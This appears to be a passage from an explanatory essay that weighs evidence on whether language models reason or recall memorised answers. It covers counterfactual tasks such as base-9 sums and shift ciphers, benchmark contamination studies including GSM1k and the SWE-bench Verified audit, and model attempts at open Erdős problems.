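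A model can fail the altered task even if it wasn't relying on recall of the original. It may have misunderstood the instruction, so the researchers also asked an easier question that depends on the same change, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (it is 20). The altered task may also be harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. To name a note of a well-known tune in an unusual key, a musician might first recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

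The hardest confound to remove is practice. Most adults would add more slowly in base 9 and make more mistakes, even though they know how to carry. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people would catch up with enough time. A gap between the familiar and altered versions therefore doesn't by itself show whether a system is reciting or has a method but lacks practice. The measured gap may also be too small, because the training text may contain some of the altered versions.

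### GPT-4's results

The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, all from 2023 or earlier. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on some of the tasks when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a program returns | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
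| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Placing objects by compass directions | North and south swapped | 98.0% | 71.0% |
| Placing objects by compass directions | All directions rotated by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100.0% | 61.0% |

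Every score fell, but not all of them fell close to chance. Half of the chess openings were legal, so a score of 53.6 percent is barely better than guessing. In the SET task, GPT-4 had to find the third card of a set among the ten left on the board, so random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. GPT-4 scored 61 percent, so it was often applying the new rule.

GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstood instructions are unlikely to explain its failures. It named the next number in base 9 correctly 90 percent of the time. After the 180-degree rotation, it stated the new compass directions perfectly but placed only 9 percent of the arrangements correctly. Confusion about the task is harder to rule out for the other models. Claude passed the base 9 check only 47.5 percent of the time, so its score of 0.9 percent on the sums may partly reflect such confusion.

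GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so there is far more text about them. GPT-4 scored 74.0 percent in base 16, 60.2 percent in base 8, 56.5 percent in base 11 and 38.6 percent in base 9. Difficulty doesn't explain these differences either, since base 16 is much farther from base 10 than base 9 or base 11 is, and it needs six extra digit symbols. With guitar chords, GPT-4 likewise did best on the altered tuning that guitarists use most often.

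So familiarity matters a great deal, but it is less clear that GPT-4 was reciting, because a common base gives a model more practice at the method as well as more answers to memorize. Wu and colleagues tested longer sums to separate these two explanations. In base 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 98.2 percent for two-digit numbers to 83.4 percent for four-digit numbers, while in base 16 it fell from 74.0 to 9.1 percent. They attribute the slow decline in base 10 to memorization, since length makes little difference when an answer is looked up. That is doubtful for four-digit sums, because there are 81 million of them and few can have appeared in the training text often enough for a model to store them. A model that had practiced the method well would make fewer errors per digit, so its accuracy would also decline slowly.

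Adding worked examples to the prompt gives better evidence that the model has a method. With 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 48.1, 67.0, 79.7, 85.8 and 88.4 percent, respectively. In base 8, a single example raised it from 60.2 to 97.3 percent. Recalling base-10 answers could not produce that score, because only about a quarter of two-digit sums in base 8 involve no carrying and come out the same in both bases. It seems much more likely that GPT-4 could already add in base 8 than that it had stored most of the 3,136 possible sums. In both bases, the score without an example understated what the model could do.

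Wu and colleagues point out that the gap shrank but stayed substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16, and that the improvement was leveling off. They also found that models that did better on the usual version of a task tended to do better on the altered one. They conclude that reasoning and reciting coexist, so their results don't support critics who cite them as proof that GPT-4 only recited.

### A rotated color space

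Yetman describes an earlier experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which changing the task made no difference. They gave a pretrained GPT model sixty color codes with their names. Each code lists the amounts of red, green and blue, so [255, 165, 0] is orange. All sixty examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name colors from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 percent of the time. That is probably an underestimate, because answers had to match exactly, so "wine" counted as wrong if the expected name was "dark red".

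The researchers then rotated the color space. Every code got a different name, but the relations between colors, such as which ones were close together, stayed the same. A model relying on remembered pairs of codes and names should have done worse, because those pairs were now wrong. The model tested scored 36 percent after the rotation and 13 percent when the researchers paired codes and names at random, which destroyed the relations.

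These scores are low and come from a single kind of task, but stored pairs can't explain why the model did as well with the wrong pairs as with the right ones. It could still have learned from its training text that red is closer to orange than to green. It would then be recalling the structure of the colors, and would have to work out each answer by fitting that structure to the examples.

The result seems to conflict with GPT-4's failure on the rotated compass. One difference is that GPT-4 got only a description of the new directions, while the color model saw sixty examples of the new arrangement. This difference and GPT-4's improvement in base 9 suggest that these models were better at learning a changed rule from examples than at applying one from a description. Most people would need only the description, at least for a compass.

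### Ciphers and unlikely answers

A correct method for reversing a list of words works equally well whether or not the result makes sense. But McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that language models, because they are trained to predict internet text, would be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood. A test could have proved this prediction wrong, which makes it a better use of facts about training than arguing that a next-token predictor can't reason.

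"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. GPT-4 reversed lists of words correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53 percent when it was an unlikely one. When asked to count letters, it correctly answered 30 for a string of 30 but also answered 30 for a string of 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29.

This design keeps the rule the same, so it avoids the main objection to tests like base 9, which is that the altered rule may be harder. McCoy and colleagues also compared common rules with rare ones. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

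One well-known test uses the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers, and it is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

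That wrong answer shows how a model can mix the two processes. It has the right number of words, its first four words have the right lengths, and "not" is correct. GPT-4 had evidently used some of the coded text and filled in the rest to make a likely sentence. Across many examples of a simple cipher, it decoded 51 percent correctly when the answer was likely text and 13 percent when the answer was unlikely text.

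Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied the cipher further in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. They encoded seven-letter strings with every shift from 1 to 25 and sorted them by the probability GPT-2 assigned to the decoded word. These ranged from likely words such as "mariner" and "paywall" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, and compared the results with those that four ways of solving the task would produce.

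A program that follows the rule exactly scores 100 percent at every shift. A model that has only memorized common ciphers does far better at 13 than elsewhere. One that guesses likely words does better on "mariner" than on "xcbrouw". The remaining possibility is noisy reasoning, in which the model follows the rule but sometimes slips, so that more steps mean more errors. Suppose it moves one letter by one place at a time and gets each move right with probability p. It can also save work by going forward instead of back, since a shift of 25 is undone by moving one place forward. The chance of decoding a seven-letter word at shift k is then

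p^(7 × min(k, 26 − k)).

If p is 0.99, that gives 81 percent for a shift of 3, 43 percent for 12, 40 percent for 13 and 93 percent for 25.

The models' results combined three of these patterns. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew and rose again between 20 and 25, as the noisy method predicts. It also peaked at 13, where that method should do worst, which is the clearest sign of memorization. GPT-4's accuracy also varied from 26 to 70 percent depending on the probability of the answer.

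GPT-4 was nearly perfect at an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it would have been nearly perfect with letters too if it had applied the same procedure without error. Instead, it averaged 32 percent when it decoded one letter at a time, and it scored zero at most shifts when it used no intermediate steps. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models both memorize and reason genuinely, though probabilistically. I would not expect a lookup table to make accuracy vary smoothly with the number of steps, or a pure procedure to make it peak at a shift of 13.

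### Reasoning models on the same ciphers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the earlier experiments with o1-preview, the first version of o1 that OpenAI released. It did far better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of a list of words with 100 percent accuracy, and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9 percent. Earlier models had shown large gaps between the common and rare versions of at least some of these tasks.

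Two scores near 100 percent can hide a difference, though, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. On ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the decoded text was probable, but did better with 13 when the text was less probable. It also wrote far more intermediate tokens for rare acronyms than for common ones, although its accuracy was almost the same. The extra steps apparently made up for a lack of familiarity, much as Wu and colleagues expect extra time to do for people.

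o1-preview was still more accurate on ciphers when the decoded text was more probable, with accuracy ranging from 47 to 92 percent. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may drift toward likely text as it writes its steps, or may favor a chain of steps because the final answer looks plausible.

More recently, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, used part of the data from Prabhakar and colleagues to test several models on 25 words at each of the 25 shifts. With a simple prompt to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44.2 percent of the words, GPT-4o 79.5 percent, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini 98.4 percent at its highest effort setting. o3-mini made ten errors in 625 words, so it could hardly have done much better at a shift of 13 than at the others. But all the words came from the most probable group, so the test can't show whether o3-mini would do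 as well on improbable ones like "xcbrouw".

In the same study, o3-mini's accuracy dropped to 24.6 percent when Chen and colleagues used a different prompt to make it choose a strategy first. They attribute the drop to incorrectly formatted answers. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the model couldn't decode ciphers.

### Planning problems in disguise

Kambhampati's group changes the words of a task and leaves its rules alone. In Mystery Blocksworld, the disguised version of their block-stacking problems, a problem might say "whistle" where the original says "pick up". Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared models on 600 problems in both forms. They also made a new version with random strings of characters as names, in case the original disguise had got into the training data. These are the results without a worked example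 in the prompt:

| Model | Plain words | Disguised words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 0.2% | not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0.0% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | not reported |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

A worked example helped GPT-4 a little with the disguised problems, but no model without reasoning training reached 5 percent. To test whether the new words were distracting the model or making the problem hard to follow, the researchers gave GPT-4 a translation of the disguised terms. If it could translate the problem and then solve it as usual, it should have scored close to the roughly 35 percent it got on the plain version, but it scored 10 percent. Its performance on the plain problems depended heavily on the familiar words, which fits Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval.

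The two o1 models are harder to fit into that account. On plain problems, o1-mini scored a little lower than Llama, but it solved 19.1 percent of the disguised ones, while Llama solved 0.8 percent. So reasoning training changed how well success carried over to new words, not just how many familiar problems the model could solve. o1-preview solved 37.3 percent of the problems that used random strings, and it can't have done so by having seen those names before, because the strings were new.

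Its lower score on random strings could mean that it had seen the older disguise in training. But Valmeekam and colleagues also changed the prompt format, giving the whole problem in a formal planning language, so the strings may not be the only cause. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports that o1-preview's score also fell in Logistics, another standard planning domain, from 94 percent on the original problems to 52 percent when they were disguised with random strings.

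Random names also made the model worse at judging whether a problem had a solution. It recognized 16 percent of the impossible problems, compared with 27 percent when they were written in plain words. It also called 11.5 percent of the solvable problems impossible, a mistake it had not made with plain words. These results date from September 2024, so they are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

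### Practice or a general method?

Some models trained by reinforcement learning still have this problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave two such models, with 7 billion and 3 billion weights, problems whose rules contradicted what they had learned. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2 to 36.0 percent. The paper concludes that models consistently recite what they learned instead of applying the new rule. But both models still got more than a third of the altered problems right, so "consistently" is too strong unless guessing accounts for those answers. Both models are also very small by current standards.

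Where the gap between familiar and altered tasks has closed, the model may have learned a general method, or its developers may have trained it on the altered tasks. Such training would be easy, since Wu and colleagues and McCoy and colleagues put their data online in 2023. A short program can also generate any number of ciphers or sums in base 9 and check the answers, as reinforcement learning requires. OpenAI hasn't published the details of how it trained o1, so outsiders can't rule out that it used such tasks.

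But practice on altered tasks can also teach a method. A pupil who practices addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 and can then add in base 13 has learned how bases work, even if it took many exercises. Researchers who train their own model could test it the same way by leaving some bases or shifts out of the training data. With a commercial model, they have to invent a change after its training has ended, as Kambhampati's group did with the random strings.

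The cipher also shows that a small table can be part of a general method. Decoding every shift requires only 650 facts such as "at a shift of 3, F stands for C", one for each of 26 letters at each of 25 shifts. A model that has memorized them all and applies them letter by letter can decode any string, just as a pupil who knows the multiplication table can multiply large numbers. It would do as well on "xcbrouw" as on "mariner". A model that guesses the word from a few letters would do much worse on "xcbrouw", and o1-preview's accuracy, which ranged from 47 to 92 percent, suggests that it was still partly guessing.

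## Do high test scores come from having seen the questions?

Students who see an exam paper in advance can score well without learning the subject. A language model can do the same if its training corpus contains the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. Some contamination is hard to avoid because most benchmarks are on the public internet, and so is much of the training text. It is therefore useful to measure how much of a score contamination explains.

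### How test questions get into the corpus

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 grade-school math problems. In one of them, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624.

The corpus may contain this question word for word because a developer's crawler copied a page that lists the benchmark. It may instead contain a German translation, a paraphrase in which Ana mails three pages to each of her two cousins every Monday and Thursday, or only a published solution, such as "12 pages a week, so 624 a year" in a forum post. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also lists discussions of a question and synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. A developer who removes every exact copy may leave all the other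 forms in the corpus.

Exact copies of test questions can also slip past developers' filters. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3, a model from the OLMo family. They found at least 49.5 percent of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data, although the developers had filtered their corpus for test questions. The developers have since fixed the error, which outsiders could not have found if the corpus had been secret.

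Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model enough to solve it. They searched all of the post-training data and 1 percent of the pretraining data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate, and so did 75.9 percent of the problems they took from the programming contest site Codeforces.

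This definition of leakage is very broad. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is a piece of code that does the same. Programming courses teach this task, so the definition would also count much of a programmer's education as leakage.

### What the detection methods miss

Developers usually search the corpus for sequences that also occur in the test. GPT-3's developers looked for shared sequences of 13 words, and GPT-4's looked for matching strings of 50 characters. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied these and other published filters to their semantic duplicates, no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of them. Together, the filters removed 10.87 percent for Codeforces and 0.57 percent for MBPP. Olmo's developers had already filtered the corpus, so the easiest cases were probably gone, and the same filters may do better on raw text.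 But a translation shares almost no word sequences with the original, so no filter of this kind will catch it.

A search by meaning catches more. It turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for texts with similar lists. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper on a compact model for robots and similar devices, combined this with a search for shared five-word sequences. A person or another model still has to check the matches, because even among the most similar pairs in the Olmo 3 study, 15 to 40 percent were not duplicates.

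People who can't search a model's training corpus can give the model the first half of a test question and see whether it writes the second half, much as Carlini and colleagues tested for stored passages. If the second half contains arbitrary details and the model gets them right, it has almost certainly seen the question. A failure proves little, because the model may have learned from the question without storing the exact wording, seen only a paraphrase, or refused to recite anything.

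The remaining method compares a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. It doesn't require access to the training data, and it can detect exposure to paraphrases and solutions as well as exact copies, since none of them should exist before the question is published. But it depends on knowing the cutoff date and the later questions being about as hard as the earlier ones. It also can't rule out that a "new" question closely resembles an old one.

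### A new test that matches the old one

The cleanest way to measure the effect is to write a new test that closely matches a known one and keep it offline. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Paid annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty, without help from any language model. Other annotators solved each problem independently, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answers disagreed. They then removed more problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's. The finished test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

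GSM8K and the new test, GSM1k, seem comparable. People who had to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new test may be slightly easier. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Difference |
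|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | −1.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

The largest drop on GSM1k was 8 points, and even Yi-6B-Chat kept 82 percent of its score. The leading models of the time showed essentially no drop. A model that could only return stored answers would have scored close to zero.

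Leaked questions don't fully explain the drops in scores. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, as a sign of whether it had seen the questions. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd assigned it a relatively low probability and still dropped 7.2 points. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training corpus and hardly dropped. Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions, by collecting similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best.

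The leading models may have avoided a drop in scores because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Mistral Large was the only model from the company Mistral that showed no drop. It seems unlikely that Mistral kept the test out of only its largest model's training data, so Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation.

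Even a new test that closely matches the original can miss some of the advantage a model gains from having seen the questions. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Its accuracy on that half rose from 66 percent to about 86 percent. It rose just as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. Comparing the two halves would therefore have shown no contamination, even though the training had raised the score by about 20 points.

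They then mixed the reworded questions into ordinary training data at a rate they estimate is realistic, four duplicates of each affected question per 10,000 training examples. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of the benchmark than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean model got worse during training. The estimate also assumes that half of a benchmark leaks at once, which made the duplicates 5 percent of the training data.

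Recall can't explain a gain on questions the model never saw. The model had learned something about MuSR problems in general, perhaps a template of the kind that Yang and colleagues describe. The researchers call this "shallow generalization" because the gain didn't carry over to True Detective, a different set of mystery puzzles. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, since Olmo 3 does little better than guessing on those puzzles. The learning was less shallow when they trained the model on reworded MBPP problems, which raised its score on another programming test, HumanEval, from 55.3 to 67.0 percent.

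### Problems published after training

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 programming problems from three contest sites and recorded the date of each, so that anyone can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. The clearest drop in scores on newer problems was in a DeepSeek base model with 33 billion weights, which solved about 60 percent of the problems LeetCode published in May 2023 and almost none of those from September 2023, around the time the model came out.

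LeetCode contributed only about 18 problems a month, so monthly scores are noisy, but that is far too large a fall to be noise. The September problems can't simply have been much harder, because several other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models, showed no drastic change over the same months. On problems from another site, AtCoder, DeepSeek's own scores stayed fairly stable. Leaked problems apparently explain nearly all of its early LeetCode score but little of its success on AtCoder. (These models are now history. The method is still useful.)

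Mathematics competitions supply new problems every year, and *MathArena* (2025) tests models on them as soon as they come out. In its 2025 results, the best models beat the top 1 percent of human participants on the included competitions, but public models scored below 40 percent on the proofs at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Olympiad's organizers keep the problems secret until the exam.

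Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model not yet public had scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. Only Google's result was officially graded. Simon Willison's weblog quotes Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, saying that IMO coordinators graded and certified it, and The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold level scores* reports confirmation from the IMO's president. Profit's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* contrasts Google's graded result with OpenAI's experimental model.

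The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their models earned all 42 points at the IMO in Shanghai in July 2026, a score only seven of the 666 human contestants matched. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems only after the students had finished. Xiaohongshu said the organizers graded its solutions and nobody helped the model.

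An American investor, Deedy Das, also reported 42 points for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. *Premieră mondială* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, reports that AI agents marked those solutions and that only the two Chinese results were officially graded. Unofficial scores can vary a lot. Das reported full marks for Moonshot's Kimi K3, while *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, from the coding software company Cline, gives it 35.

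No model could have memorized these olympiad problems before the exam. But there are many similar problems and solutions from earlier olympiads, so a new problem may still require a familiar technique.

### SWE-bench Verified

Until early 2026, AI developers routinely reported scores on SWE-bench Verified as a measure of programming ability. It contains 500 real tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before the fix, and has to write the fix. Hidden tests check whether the problem is gone and whether everything else still works. The projects and their fixes are public, and many AI developers train models on them.

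The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI, which had created the benchmark's Verified version, wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. Its audit, published as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found two separate problems.

**Flawed tests.** At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Most of these had tests that were too strict. One task's tests import a function called "get_annotation", but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three bugs.

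The 59.4 percent figure applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, so it can't be extended to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4 percent of all 500, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6 percent, not far above the record at the time.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns per task to see whether they would reveal details they could know only from training. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, produced details of the task's description and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix after seeing part of the task description, but this is weaker evidence because that part gave away most of what the fix had to do. All three models had seen at least some tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 each could recall.

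Overly strict tests lower the score of a model that hasn't seen the tasks, but contamination can cancel this out, because a model that has seen them may have memorized the arbitrary names that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had judged almost impossible. One of them needed a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't require, and the model's intermediate steps included the detail that this setting had been added to the software around version 4.1. A well-informed programmer might know that too, so this isn't clear proof that the model had seen the task itself. But if such knowledge raises the score, the benchmark only partly measures the ability to fix bugs.

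Even if memory explains all 31 successes, they make up only 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score. Memory could also have helped with ordinary tasks, but the audit doesn't estimate how much. The audit concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real programming. That is reasonable for gains of a few points near the top, but it doesn't mean the models can't program.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found less contamination and no model that could recite a complete fix, but it withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the new benchmark's tasks are broken. Meanwhile, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. That is more than the share of sound tasks, so models must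 be passing some of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Bad tests can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, even without contamination.

### How much of a score contamination can explain

Contamination usually raises scores, but its share of a score varies widely. It was close to zero for the best models on GSM8K in 2024, and close to the whole score for DeepSeek's base model on LeetCode problems from May 2023. Most measured effects are about 10 points or less, which is enough to change which of two models ranks higher or to produce the whole six-month gain on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination could explain a rise from 10 percent to 90 percent on a test only if most of the test had leaked. Leaked copies explain none of the score on new problems like those at the IMO.

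Most of these estimates come from models that are small or old by current standards. The companies with the best models keep their training data secret and may train on far more synthetic text, so the effect of paraphrases could be larger for their models. Some benchmarks, including FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, avoid the problem by keeping at least some of their questions private.

Even if a model has never seen the test questions, its score doesn't show how it got its answers. In one GSM1k problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 on the sale. A model could work out that he needs $4 more per share, or it could fill the numbers into a template from similar problems, and it would answer $44 either way. GSM1k scores can't distinguish these two methods, because annotators wrote the problems to resemble those in the older GSM8k benchmark.

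## Can retrieval explain success on problems with no published answer?

Problems that nobody has solved are the hardest test for the view that language models retrieve their answers, because there is no answer to retrieve. Defenders of that view can reasonably reply that the methods needed for a solution may be in the training text even if the solution isn't, and that a system that tries many combinations of them and checks each one might find a proof without any insight. The test also only works if the problem really is unsolved, and in October 2025 OpenAI staff publicly mistook solved problems for unsolved ones.

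### Ten problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected them on a website since 2023. The site listed 1,217 problems in September 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress.

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

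Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had "regurgitated" answers from the internet as its own. By Bloom's account, though, GPT-5 had pointed to the papers, and people at OpenAI had presented the results as new. Finding those papers was useful, since the person who maintains the list had missed them. But it was retrieval, so the episode isn't evidence of whether a model could solve a problem that has no published solution.

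### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom later helped build a much stricter test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), with 68 conjectures selected from the 652 problems still open on the site in August 2026. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had already solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. For the new set, Bloom chose problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

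Each conjecture was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A model had to prove either the conjecture or its negation. A separate program checked that the submission proved exactly the given statement and assumed nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help. It could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

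A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. All five models had the same papers and proof checker, so having these was not enough by itself to solve the problems.

One of the two solved problems, number 126, concerns a set of n whole numbers and the primes that divide the sum of at least one pair of them. For the set {1, 2, 3}, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of these primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n.

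Adamczewski and Bloom then reran Astra on the same problems with larger budgets and different settings. It solved problem 126 in all four attempts, and on a first look the four proofs contain three distinct arguments, which give different growth rates. If Astra had been reproducing a proof that leaked into its training data, we would expect the same argument each time.

These extra attempts brought the total to 5 of the 68, at a cost of over $220,000. One of the additions was the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some pairs, and trees, which are connected graphs without closed loops. The conjecture says that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points. For example, when k = 3, the only tree is a path of two edges. In a graph without such a path, no two edges share a point, so there are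 at most n/2 edges.

Astra's proof takes every possible ordering of the n points, counts the edges at whichever point comes first, and adds up the results. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orderings, and the edge counts of all the points add up to twice the number of edges, m. The total is therefore 2m(n − 1)!. An argument by induction shows that if some tree with k points is missing from the graph, this total is at most (k − 2)n!. So

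2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

A graph with more edges than that must contain the tree. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It counts the same thing in two ways, a technique that mathematics students learn early, but in 64 years nobody had published a proof that used it to settle this conjecture.

Lean makes a mistake in the proofs very unlikely, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what Erdős meant. Of the 68 statements, 50 come from a public library called Formal Conjectures. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that this library contained 3,604 statements in October 2026 and that its contributors had made 511 fixes to misstated ones. For the five solved conjectures, Bloom worked through the arguments and wrote informal explanations of them, so he would probably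 have noticed a serious mismatch.

The low score of 2 out of 68 may understate the models' ability, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Another project, First Proof, uses research problems that their authors have solved but not published, and its human referees graded ordinary written proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom report that for 7 of the 10 problems in the second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade.

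The Erdős score also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them written by a model it had not released. They cover 372 problems or groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover roughly 9 percent of them.

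About 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A Lean proof can also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge led a team that examined OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, which would mean the model produced two different proofs.

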